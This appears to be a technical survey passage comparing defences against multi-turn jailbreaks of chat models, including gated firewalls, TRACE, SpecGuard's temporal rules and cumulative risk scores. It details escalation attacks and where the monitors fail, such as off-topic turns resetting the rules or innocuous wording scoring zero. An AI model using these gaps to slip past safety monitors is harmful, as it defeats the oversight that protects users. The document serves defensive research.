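Guida and colleagues used Qwen3 8B as the overseer to protect a Mistral model. They replayed 100 direct harmful requests and 50 conversations from each of three multi-turn sources: Crescendo, the ActorAttack part of SafeMTData, and MHJ. A much larger Qwen model judged every delivered reply. They counted an attack as contained if the firewall blocked it before the system delivered anything harmful. Some attacks are neither successful nor contained, because the chat model never produces anything harmful and the firewall never blocks them.

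| Attacks | Success with no defence | Success with the best of five other defences | Success with the firewall | Contained by the firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 45% | 0% | 1% | 92% |
| Crescendo | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ActorAttack | 30% | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| MHJ | 74% | 26% | 14% | 86% |

The other defences were three guard models and two systems that reduce the conversation to a risk score. The firewall refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts from XSTest, while the others refused between 3% and 22%.

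The ActorAttack and MHJ results are more impressive than the Crescendo result, because only five of the 50 Crescendo attacks succeeded without a defence. The firewall blocked all 50, but the other 45 would probably have ended without harm anyway. Blocking an attacker early may still be the right decision, even if the attack would have failed.

With 50 conversations per set, each conversation counts for two percentage points, so chance matters a lot. ActorAttack succeeded more often with Llama Guard 3 in place (36%) than with no defence (30%). A filter that only blocks messages and replies is unlikely to have caused this, so the difference is probably due to random variation in Mistral's replies. Over five runs, the firewall's attack success rate on MHJ averaged 11%, plus or minus 8 points. The firewall's advantages over the two scoring systems on ActorAttack and MHJ were statistically significant,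 but its advantage on MHJ over Granite Guardian, the best guard model there, was not.

Those two systems may also be better than the comparison suggests. Guida and colleagues rebuilt them from published descriptions and set their constants by hand, and one rebuilt version lacked the original's component for evaluating replies. They also developed the gates' instructions on the first conversations in each test set, which probably favoured the firewall. The attack success rate was still only 4% for ActorAttack and 14% for MHJ on conversations they had set aside, although they describe a held-out evaluation of the instructions as future work. The judge and the overseer come from the same family of models, so they may miss the same kinds of harm.

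A different overseer, Gemma 4 31B, reduced attack success on MHJ to 6%, so a stronger judge may close some of the remaining gap. But a strong general-purpose model isn't necessarily the best judge. Hu and colleagues' small trained detector had higher recall and fewer false alarms than Claude Opus 4.7.

Two smaller tests covered attacks that the standard sets lack. In the first, 16 users falsely claimed authority, for example by posing as the system's developer. The context gate blocked 12 of them and none of 10 harmless users who mentioned a role. Most of the attacks it missed used invented credentials, which it lets through to avoid refusing real professionals. In the second, Guida and colleagues wrote 20 attacks aimed at gaps between the gates, and the firewall stopped 18. The two it missed involved splitting a task into parts.

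### What the consistency gate contributes

Guida and colleagues recorded which gate fired first in each blocked conversation and what would have happened without the consistency gate.

| | Crescendo | ActorAttack | MHJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations blocked, out of 50 | 50 | 39 | 43 |
| Consistency gate fired first | 48 | 14 | 27 |
| Output gate fired first | 2 | 21 | 12 |
| Intent or context gate fired first | 0 | 4 | 4 |
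| Contained with the gate | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| Contained without the gate | 72% | 64% | 72% |
| Attack success with the gate | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Attack success without the gate | 0% | 4% | 16% |

The consistency gate fired first in 89 conversations across the three sets, but it was the only thing that prevented harm in just two of them. Without it, the other gates would still have contained 61, usually by catching a harmful draft. Another 26 would have ended with no harmful reply because Mistral refused or answered harmlessly. These counts explain why the gate looks essential in the first rows but almost unnecessary in the last two.

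The output gate matters more by this measure. Without it, attack success rose from 2% to 16% on ActorAttack and from 14% to 32% on MHJ. In ActorAttack, the harmful material often comes together only in the reply, so a gate that reads the conversation before the reply is written can't find it.

Still, one reason to keep the consistency gate is that it stops most escalation attacks before the chat model has written anything harmful, so the system doesn't depend on a single check of the draft. The experiment may also understate the gate's value, because the users' messages were fixed. Guida and colleagues ran each conversation once with blocking turned off, recorded all four gates' verdicts, and worked out what each combination would have done. A real attacker who wasn't blocked could have used the extra turns to try something else.

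Nobody has measured how often the consistency gate blocks a student whose questions become more detailed or a writer whose plot becomes darker. XSTest consists of single messages, so the gate never ran on it, and removing the gate left the refusal rate at 8%. The gate lowers attack success by at most two points on these attack sets, so even a modest false positive rate in long conversations could outweigh that benefit. The overseer's three or four calls per turn also add a delay, which Guida and colleagues did not measure.

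### Weighing a harmless reading against a harmful one

The consistency gate asks only for evidence of an attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train the chat model itself to consider an innocent explanation as well. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It has four parts:

- Cues, which are signs of manipulation from a list of 11. They include gradual escalation, splitting a task, claiming authority and using an earlier refusal as leverage.
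- A harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation, each with an explanation and a plausibility score from 1 to 10.
- A jailbreak score from 1 to 5.
- An action. The model answers fully at scores of 1 or 2, gives general help without operational detail at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

The instructions for the harmless reading are to check whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order. This check is close to the purpose test, which conversation A fails from the third request on. The escalation cue resembles the direction test because it covers movement from a broad subject towards harmful specifics.

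The two plausibility scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. An ambiguous conversation can score 6 on both, and one with little evidence either way can score low on both. A single probability of attack might be 50% for each of these conversations.

Miah and colleagues generated 4,000 attack conversations with five automated methods and added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example assessments. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these, then trained it further with rewards for accurate scores, correct cues and replies that suited the correct action. They penalised a jailbreak score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high.

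The test used 120 harmful requests kept out of training. The attacking model, Qwen3 32B, was larger than the target, could respond to its replies and had several attempts at each request. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. These conditions make the test much harder than replaying fixed messages. STAIR, on average the strongest of the other defences, trains a model to reason about the safety of single prompts.

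| Defence for Llama 3.1 8B | Success, average of seven attacks | X-Teaming | Crescendo | Harmless prompts answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 90.8% | 74.2% | 93.0% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 44.2% | 10.0% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, imitation only | 29.0% | 38.3% | 40.8% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, full training | 14.5% | 20.8% | 14.2% | 93.3% |

TRACE greatly reduced attack success without making the model refuse more harmless prompts. It also worked against two kinds of attack missing from its training, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training reduced the average attack success rate against Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. By Miah and colleagues' measure, each successful attack took between 3.1 and 122 times as much effort as before, depending on the kind of attack.

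It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from comparing turns. In attack conversations, the model reported at least one cue on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but it almost never reported any in harmless conversations. This suggests that it responds to accumulating evidence. But TRACE also reduced the rate at which a single-message attack succeeded within three attempts from 67.5% to 11.7%. A single message has no earlier turns to compare, so some of the benefit must come from recognising harmful requests better in general.

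Miah and colleagues showed that in conversations with a harmful-reading score of 5 or 6, the model moves from declining to answering as the harmless-reading score rises. This would happen if the model used both readings, but it could also happen if the model had already settled on an action and wrote scores to match. They didn't test a version without the cues or the two readings.

The results also depend heavily on the rewards used in training. In another experiment, Miah and colleagues replaced the detailed reward for replies with one based mainly on harm, and removed the sensitive but harmless conversations from the second stage of training. The model still wrote the same kind of assessment. X-Teaming's success rate fell to 0.8%, but the model refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, one of the two over-refusal sets, compared with 7.0% for the normal version. A model that writes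 this structured comparison can therefore be either helpful or extremely cautious. Both over-refusal sets contain only single prompts, so they don't test long, harmless conversations.

### Letting a program do the comparison

A judge has to identify events scattered over a conversation and work out whether their order matters. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that language models are poor at the second task. Their accuracy fell markedly when events were further apart and when there were more rules and relevant facts.

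Alamdari and colleagues therefore have a language model label the events and a program check the labels against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In one of their examples, a shop's chatbot must not ship a product before payment is confirmed. The model only has to recognise payment and shipping, and the program checks which came first. With this setup, small labelling models matched or outperformed much larger models that judged whole records by themselves.

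These rules concern what a company's AI product does, and a condition like "payment before shipping" is more precise than "the user is escalating". The result is a good reason to use a program to compare events, but it doesn't show that anyone can write adequate rules for jailbreaks.

### SpecGuard's facts and rules

Li, Chen and colleagues attempted this with SpecGuard, released in October 2026. It describes each turn using 15 facts, each either true or false:

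- Six concern the user's message, such as whether it pursues a harmful objective, asks for steps to carry something out, continues an earlier request or makes it more specific.
- Seven concern the reply, such as whether it has substantive content, gives a procedure, names a method or effectively refuses.
- Two concern the history: whether the conversation is about a harmful objective, and whether an earlier turn established the objective that the user now refers to.

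Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded any fact labelling the turn as unsafe, because a rule that relied on such a fact would only reproduce a judgement already made elsewhere.

Ten rules then define the forbidden combinations. Four apply within a single turn, for example when a harmful request gets a reply with instructions. The other six apply across two consecutive turns and cover a harmful objective that the user continues or makes more specific, a refusal followed by a renewed request that gets help, and detailed help with something harmful in both turns. All ten apply only if the chat model gives substantive help.

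The rule for escalation is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(U_h \land \mathbf{X}(U_\uparrow \land Q_A)\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn", $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn" and $\land$ means "and". $U_h$ is true when the user pursues a harmful objective, and $U_\uparrow$ is true when the user makes the request more specific or practical. $Q_A$ is true when the reply has substantive content, includes at least one kind of useful detail and isn't in effect a refusal. The rule forbids the model from fulfilling a more specific or practical request on the turn immediately after one in which the user pursues a harmful objective.

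#### Running the rule on conversation A

SpecGuard turns each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The escalation rule needs three:

- Searching: the previous turn had no harmful objective.
- Waiting: the previous turn had one, so the next turn could complete the pattern.
- Violation: the pattern is complete. The automaton never leaves this state, because later turns can't undo what has happened.

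Suppose that SpecGuard extracts the facts correctly, and that it treats the third request in conversation A as pursuing a harmful objective.

| Turn | Request | Facts that matter for this rule | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a door lock works | No harmful objective | Searching |
| 2 | Why some locks are harder to pick | No harmful objective | Searching |
| 3 | Which lock the neighbour, away until Sunday, probably has | Harmful objective | Waiting |
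| 4 | How to open that one | More specific request; draft reply gives steps | Violation |

SpecGuard holds back the draft reply until it has checked all the rules, so it can withhold the instructions at turn 4. If the chat model refuses instead, $Q_A$ is false and no violation occurs. The automaton then waits again if the fourth request also counts as pursuing a harmful objective, and otherwise goes back to searching. Conversation B has no harmful objective, so the automaton never leaves the searching state, even though the user's requests narrow just as much. If the model helped the user in conversation C, a rule that applies within a single turn would catch the first harmful answer.

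This rule can stop the reply only if SpecGuard recognises a harmful objective at turn 3. Otherwise, the automaton is still searching when the decisive request arrives. SpecGuard extracts facts with 52 text matchers, made from dictionaries and patterns in Chinese and English, and six more that connect the pieces of evidence. It doesn't use a language model for this. A question about which lock a neighbour has contains no obviously harmful words. The main list of harm domains includes violence, financial crime and privacy but not burglary, so the evidence would have to fit a broader category such as unethical behaviour. A language model would probably understand the mention of the neighbour's absence more reliably.

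The rules connect only neighbouring turns. If the user asked about soup between turns 3 and 4, the escalation automaton would return to searching. SpecGuard relies on its two history facts to track an objective over longer gaps, so the text matchers, rather than the rules, do some of the comparison between turns.

#### Detection results

Li, Chen and colleagues fixed the facts and rules before testing them on 10,075 conversations. They compared SpecGuard with four open guard models, which classified each exchange separately and raised an alarm for the conversation if they flagged any turn.

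| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Best guard model's F1 | F1 without cross-turn rules | Alarms added by cross-turn rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.759 | 0.975 | 25 true, 1 false |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.652 | 0.899 | 172 true, 14 false |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.717 | 0.877 | 184 true, 5 false |

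The last two columns are the best evidence in this area that comparing turns improves detection, because they use the same extracted facts and differ only in whether the cross-turn rules are applied. On SafeMTData, adding these rules raises recall from about 80% to 91% and the false positive rate only from about 3.2% to 3.6%. The gain may understate how much earlier turns help, because one of the within-turn rules already uses a fact about them.

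The gain is much smaller on the Chinese part of SafeDialBench, perhaps because of how it is labelled. Li, Chen and colleagues count a conversation there as positive only if the chat model gave an unsafe reply. The set consists of attempted jailbreaks, so the negatives are presumably attempts that failed. A detector can largely separate the two groups by recognising a harmful reply, which often requires reading only one turn. In SafeMTData, the positives are complete ActorAttack conversations, including some in which the model finally refuses, so evidence from several turns should matter more.

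This also affects the false positive rates, which on SafeDialBench seem to measure how often SpecGuard flags failed attacks rather than people with harmless purposes. Even so, a rate of 10.7% is high, and most alarms could be false in a service where few conversations are attacks.

Surprisingly, dictionaries and patterns do much better than guard models with billions of parameters. One reason is that the guard models received each exchange on its own, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with the whole conversation. Another may be that the test sets use more uniform language than real users do. Direct copying is less of a concern because the development data came from other collections, but those collections included jailbreak examples that could resemble the test attacks in style.

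Text matching is fast. SpecGuard processed the English SafeDialBench conversations in an average of 13.8 milliseconds per turn on a laptop-class processor, without a graphics processor or any calls to a language model. This takes far less computation than the Cognitive Firewall's three or four calls per turn.

#### Where the guarantees begin

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that each automaton reports a violation exactly when the extracted facts satisfy its rule, and that live checking and a later audit of the same conversation reach the same verdict. Every alarm comes with a record of the rule, turns, facts and text behind it, and anyone can rerun the check. In a test with 5,000 randomly generated sequences of facts, rerunning the check reproduced the alarm for all 1,652 records.

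The proofs cover only what happens after SpecGuard has turned the text into facts. If it wrongly infers that the user in B has a harmful objective, the proof guarantees only that the automaton will apply the rule correctly to that wrong fact. A reviewer could at least see from the record which words caused the mistake. A one-sentence reason from a language-model judge is easier to read, but it may not describe what determined the label.

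Small errors in extraction can also add up. The escalation rule applies only when a harmful objective, a more specific request, substantive content and useful detail are all present and an effective refusal is absent. If SpecGuard got each of these right 95% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Another rule might catch some of the attacks that this one misses. The detection results reflect extraction errors, but Li, Chen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of each fact, so it's hard to tell whether a missed attack calls for a better matcher or another rule.

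This problem is smaller when the events have a fixed form. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules about the order of events to AI agents that call software tools. A program can read the name and inputs of a tool call directly, but must infer a harmful objective from ordinary language.

SpecGuard's threat model assumes an attacker who chooses each message in response to the conversation so far, but the tests use only fixed transcripts. The attackers in some transcripts had adapted to a chat model's replies, but none had adapted to SpecGuard. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them, but argue that explicit rules mostly benefit defenders, who can inspect and revise them. They may be right, but recall of 91% to 98% on old transcripts is weak evidence of how well SpecGuard would detect a user who is trying to avoid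 the matchers. TRACE's tests are more demanding in this respect because the attacker could respond to the defended model's replies, although the attacker wasn't designed to exploit TRACE's list of cues.

Li, Chen and colleagues say they know of no earlier formal specification of multi-turn jailbreaks, but SpecGuard's general approach isn't unique. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which also turns messages into true-or-false facts and checks safety rules over the sequence. According to the survey, the basic logic behind such rules has no arithmetic. It can easily express that a refusal came before a harmful answer, but a limit on how often something happens within a moving window of turns needs a special encoding or a language that can calculate with numbers. SpecGuard's rules therefore don't add up weak evidence, so no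 automaton reports a violation after five slightly suspicious turns that complete no forbidden pattern.

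## Turning evidence from many turns into a running score

Some attacks leave several weak warning signs, none of which meets all the conditions of a written rule or is strong enough for a judge to block on one verdict. A running score can combine them. After each turn, the system converts the evidence into a number, combines it with the numbers from earlier turns and compares the result with a threshold.

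### Four ways to combine the same five numbers

Suppose a detector gives the five turns of an attack evidence values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, where a higher value means a more suspicious turn. These values are invented. The table shows their mean, their maximum, their plain sum and a sum with decay, which keeps only 30% of the previous total at each turn:

$$D_t = 0.3\,D_{t-1} + x_t$$

| | Evidence | Mean | Maximum | Plain sum | Sum with decay 0.3 |
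|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| After turn 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| After turn 3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.84 |
| After turn 4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| After turn 5 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.45 |
| Same values in reverse order, at the end | | 0.66 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.42 |
| Harmless conversation of 20 turns, at the end | 0.2 each | 0.20 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.29 |

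The mean ends at 0.66, below the evidence from each of the last three turns, because the mild opening turns lower it. The maximum rises with the escalation but doesn't reflect repetition, so one turn at 0.6 gives the same score as ten such turns.

The plain sum rates the long harmless conversation as more dangerous than the attack, yet it could still look accurate in a test where attacks are longer than harmless conversations. Length also inflated the accuracy of Ozmen and Majumdar's classifiers. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) describe their version of CoSafe, where every positive conversation has three user messages and every negative one has a single message, so a program that only counted messages would classify every conversation correctly.

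The decayed sum handles both the reversed and the harmless conversation sensibly, but it discounts evidence so quickly that after three turns only 2.7% of the original weight remains ($0.3^3$).

### Why averages miss persistence

In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) examines the problem for proxies, which are programs that inspect every request a company's application sends to the chat model. Corll's proxy searches each message for several categories of suspicious phrase, such as a claim that someone in authority has approved the request. Each category has a weight, and a message's score is the total weight of the categories it matches, up to 1. The proxy computes this score without calling a language model.

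A natural way to combine these scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is an average that gives later messages more weight. But for any positive weights $w_i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \le \max_i s_i$$

If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation runs, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Five of the nine attacks Corll wrote by hand stayed below the threshold even though every user message in them matched a pattern.

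Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\big(1,\; \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(k-1) + \text{bonuses}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the share of messages that match any category, and $k$ is the number of different categories matched. A bonus of 0.2 applies if scores rise over at least three consecutive turns, and one of 0.7 applies if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 in one category now gets $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$, and the proxy blocks it. If only the last of four messages matches, with a score of 0.3, the result is about 0.41 and the conversation continues.

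Despite its name, the formula accumulates evidence only in a limited sense. It uses the share of messages that match, so 20 matches out of 20 score the same as four out of four, and harmless messages lower the share. In Corll's main test, the proxy missed 54 attacks, 15 of which were escalating conversations whose harmless openings had lowered the share.

In that test, the proxy had a recall of 90.8% on 588 attacks and a false positive rate of 1.2% on 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless conversations were real ones from WildChat, although Corll had kept only those with every turn marked non-toxic. The recall is less informative, because Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from sentences in the categories the proxy searches for. On SafeMTData, where the messages are innocuously worded, recall was 0%, because no method of combining scores can raise an alarm when every message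 scores zero.

### Temporal Context Awareness

Temporal Context Awareness (TCA) is the system for which Kulkarni and Namer proposed checking intention consistency across turns. Its analyser, a language model, reads the user's message and the chat model's reply together, classifies the intent and gives the turn a risk rating $I_t$. A second component looks for the system's four warning patterns, such as a change of subject area, and adds the weights of those it finds to get $P_t$. The running score is

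$$R_t = a\,R_{t-1} + b\,I_t + c\,P_t$$

The system lets the conversation continue if the score is below a warning threshold, warns the user if the score is between the warning and blocking thresholds, and otherwise blocks. In Kulkarni and Namer's one worked example, the warning threshold is 1.65 and the blocking threshold is 2.475. The user begins with a story about the exploitation of robots, then moves on to trafficking and evading the police.

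| Turn | Rating $I_t$ | Patterns $P_t$ | Score $R_t$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.12 | Warn |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.256 | Block |

Kulkarni and Namer don't state the weights in the paper, but it is possible to infer them. If the score starts at zero and the weights sum to one, then

$$4b + 0.6c = 2.12, \qquad 2.12a + 5b + 0.6c = 3.256, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

The only solution is $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$. Such round numbers make the two assumptions plausible, but the weights are still inferred.

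With these weights, the example doesn't show any benefit from memory. The first turn adds 0.636 to the score, but the second contributes $0.5 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 2.62$ by itself, so the system would have blocked the second message even if the user had sent it first.

#### What the score can and can't accumulate

If the rating and patterns stay the same from turn to turn, the score approaches the value at which $R = 0.3R + 0.5I + 0.2P$, so

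$$R = \frac{0.5\,I + 0.2\,P}{0.7}$$

A user whose turns are all rated 3, with no patterns, gets scores of 1.50, 1.95, 2.09 and 2.13, and later scores settle near 2.14. The system warns this user from the second turn onwards but never blocks them, however long they continue. Corll identified this limitation. The settled score is a weighted average of $I$ and $P$, so persistence can't raise it past a threshold above that average.

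Memory does help when a high rating follows a moderate one. Suppose the analyser rates the four turns of conversation A, about door locks, at 1, 1, 3 and 4, and finds no patterns. The scores are 0.50, 0.65, 1.70 and 2.51, so the system warns the user at the third turn, about the absent neighbour's lock, and blocks the fourth, the request to open it. If the analyser rates the third turn at 2 instead, the final score is 2.36 and the system only warns the user. The outcome therefore depends on whether the analyser gives enough weight to the neighbour's absence when it rates the third turn.

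The formula has no term for a change of intention between turns, so such a change can affect the score only if the analyser raises its rating or if the change also triggers a pattern, such as a new subject area. The patterns have little influence, contributing only 0.12 of the 2.12 points at the first turn of the example. One of the two patterns found at that turn was a change of subject area, although there was no earlier turn to compare it with. Perhaps the system compares the subject with an expected one.

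#### How much testing supports it

Kulkarni and Namer evaluated their system on conversations from MHJ, including 156 rows that use obfuscation, but they give scores for only two exchanges from one conversation. They say performance was consistent across other tactics but don't report recall. MHJ contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure the false positive rate. The system adds an average of 120 to 150 milliseconds per turn.

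Kulkarni and Namer also found that errors of 10% to 15% in the weights or thresholds could cause either excessive false alarms or dangerous misses. With the inferred weights, for example, lowering the blocking threshold by 15%, to about 2.10, would block the user with a steady rating of 3 at the fourth turn instead of never. Corll's formula is similarly sensitive. Raising the weight on the share of matching messages from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a category with a weight of 0.3 could then just reach the threshold of 0.7.

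Mishra and colleagues provide better evidence on hand-set weights. Their score is a weighted sum of semantic drift (0.35), the sensitivity of the information the chat model has disclosed (0.45) and any decline in its refusals (0.20). They tested it on 600 attacks and 600 harmless conversations on matching topics, each with eight user messages. The AUROC was only about 0.60. On a version of the test with more kinds of attack, it was 0.523, barely better than guessing. A search for better weights raised this to 0.784 by putting 95% of the weight on the decline in refusals and none on drift.

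Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend a small trained network that combines these signals with several others. Trained only on their synthetic conversations, it reached an AUROC of 0.919 on conversations written by people. The attacks in that test came from CoSafe and the harmless conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chats, so differences between the two sources may explain part of that score. Even so, hand-picked weights seem a poor choice when labelled conversations are available.

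### THRD: rereading the history at every turn

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps track of earlier turns mainly by having a language model read the conversation. The system makes up to three assessments per turn. One component rates the current request from 1 to 5. A history analyser reads the conversation in order and labels it safe or unsafe, checking for role-play setups, increasingly sensitive topics and earlier turns that form steps towards a harmful goal. A third component judges whether the chat model's reply might help someone cause harm, but it runs only in certain cases, such as when the current rating is moderate.

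If $I_t$ is the current rating, the score is

$$F_t = I_t + \left(1 - \frac{I_t - 1}{4}\right)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_{t-1} = \gamma\sqrt{w_h h_{t-1} + w_v v_{t-1}}$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is 1 if the history analyser's previous verdict was unsafe, and $v_{t-1}$ is 1 if the previous reply might have helped cause harm. Each is otherwise 0. The remaining constants set how much the verdicts count.

The factor in brackets gives the past more influence when the current request looks mild. Suppose the previous verdicts make $E_{t-1}$ equal to 2. A request rated 1 then scores 3, a request rated 3 scores 4, and a request rated 5 stays at 5. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It would therefore refuse the request rated 3, which it would have answered with safety constraints without the history.

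The formula uses only the previous turn's verdicts, so the score isn't a running total. Older turns affect it if the history analyser considers them. The score also gets an extra penalty when it has not fallen over three turns. Ma and colleagues describe this penalty as a response to rising risk, but three equal scores also trigger it.

Once THRD refuses a request, it refuses every later request in the conversation without assessing it. This prevents an attacker from trying again with a milder request, but one mistaken refusal ends a harmless conversation.

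#### Which parts matter

Ma and colleagues tested THRD against attackers that could adapt to its replies. With Qwen2.5 7B as the chat model, THRD reduced X-Teaming's success rate on one set of harmful requests from 100% to 4.0%. Zhao and colleagues' method of sending attackers fake successes, applied to each turn separately, reduced it only to 63.5%. The next table shows how THRD performed with parts removed, with Llama 3 8B as the chat model.

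| Version of THRD | X-Teaming success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Complete system | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the reply check | 17.1% |
| Without the current-turn rating | 25.4% |
| Without the history analyser | 26.1% |
| Without the history analyser or the reply check | 33.3% |

The history analyser contributes a lot, and it seems to rely more on the content of earlier turns than on their order. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before giving it to the analyser, the success rate of another attack, Tempest, rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% with Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% with Llama. This is a weak test, though, because Tempest rarely succeeded even against defences that judged each turn separately.

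The formula matters little. Ma and colleagues tried several other ways to weigh and combine the earlier verdicts, and Tempest succeeded less than 2% of the time with all of them. The quality of the verdicts probably matters more, at least when they clearly separate attacks from harmless conversations.

THRD is also slow, adding about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on one consumer graphics card, mostly because of the history analyser. It raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points for both models, but XSTest contains only single messages, so it doesn't test the history analyser or the effect of permanent refusal on a long, harmless conversation.

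### The classical theory of accumulating evidence

Statisticians worked out when to stop collecting evidence long before chat models existed. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test for choosing between two hypotheses as observations arrive one at a time. Applied to a conversation, the hypotheses are that the user is attacking and that the user is harmless. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of seeing evidence $x$ at a turn of an attack, and $p_0(x)$ the probability of seeing it at a turn of a harmless conversation. Each turn contributes

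$$\ell_t = \log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}, \qquad L_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_i$$

Evidence that is more likely in an attack raises the total, and evidence that is more likely in a harmless conversation lowers it. If the designer wants a false positive rate of about $\alpha$ and is willing to miss a share $\beta$ of attacks, the test declares an attack when

$$L_t \ge \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

and declares the conversation harmless when

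$$L_t \le \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

It waits for more evidence while the total is between these limits. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are 4.50 and −2.29. A warning sign that is three times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation adds about 1.10, so four such signs bring the total to 4.39 and a fifth crosses the upper limit.

TCA's thresholds have no such connection to error rates. But Wald's test is badly suited to gradual jailbreaks because it assumes the same hypothesis is true at every turn. If each harmless-looking opening turn contributes −0.4, the total is −2.4 after six turns. The test then classifies the user as harmless and stops, so the attacker can start escalating at turn seven.

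In 1954 E. S. Page published a method for a process that starts normally and may change at an unknown time, such as a machine that begins to produce faulty parts. His cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening can't offset later evidence of an attack. When $p_1$ and $p_0$ are unknown, a designer can replace $\ell_t$ with $x_t - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a baseline slightly above the usual evidence from a harmless turn. With a baseline of 0.5, the invented attack values produce sums of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. The 20-turn harmless conversation stays at 0, so length alone no longer raises the score. Ten turns at 0.6 bring the sum to 1.0, whereas an average can't exceed the highest single-turn value.

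Unlike Wald's method, Page's controls the average time until a false alarm, not the probability that a given harmless conversation ever causes one. If a harmless conversation went on forever and its evidence sometimes exceeded the baseline, it would almost certainly cause a false alarm eventually.

*Surviving the Unseen* (You, 2026) keeps a running probability that the user has become malicious, using the estimate from one turn as the starting point for the next, so that a brief move to an unfamiliar topic need not lead to a permanent block. The system also measures how far the conversation is from normal ones and raises an alarm only if that distance is accelerating. This condition seems too strict, because an attacker who moves away steadily, through distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, has zero acceleration and never triggers the alarm.

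### SafeDream's cumulative sum

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply Page's method to signals from inside the chat model, Qwen2.5 7B. Before each reply, a small network reads the model's hidden state and estimates the risk $p_t$ that the model will comply with something harmful. SafeDream then updates

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \kappa\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the average value of the logarithm in harmless conversations. If a typical harmless turn has a risk of 10%, a turn with a risk of 30% adds about 1.35. Three of these add more than 4, although no single one looks alarming.

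When the sum is close to the alarm level, SafeDream simulates three more turns, eight times with messages from known attacks and eight times with harmless messages. If the sum rises much more in the simulated attacks, the system raises the alarm early. This comparison measures how easily an attacker could succeed from the current point. It doesn't measure the user's intention, because a harmless user could reach the same point by accident.

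#### Results

The table gives results on XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 attacks generated with X-Teaming. The last column is the average number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply.

| Version of SafeDream | Recall | False positive rate | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without the cumulative sum | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated turns | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
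| Simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

With the cumulative sum, the system raises fewer false alarms, but it also catches fewer attacks and catches them later. A higher alarm threshold without the sum might have had a similar effect, so the comparison doesn't show that accumulation was responsible. The result without simulated turns is also hard to interpret. Simulation can only add alarms in the complete system, so removing it shouldn't increase false positives unless something else changed. The risk network may have changed, since it normally trains partly on simulated turns.

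GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks and with a similar number of turns, so the system can't tell them apart by topic or length. But Yan and colleagues replaced any conversation in which one of three classifiers flagged a turn as harmful. This removed the harmless conversations that look most suspicious from the test, so the real false positive rate is probably above 7.9%.

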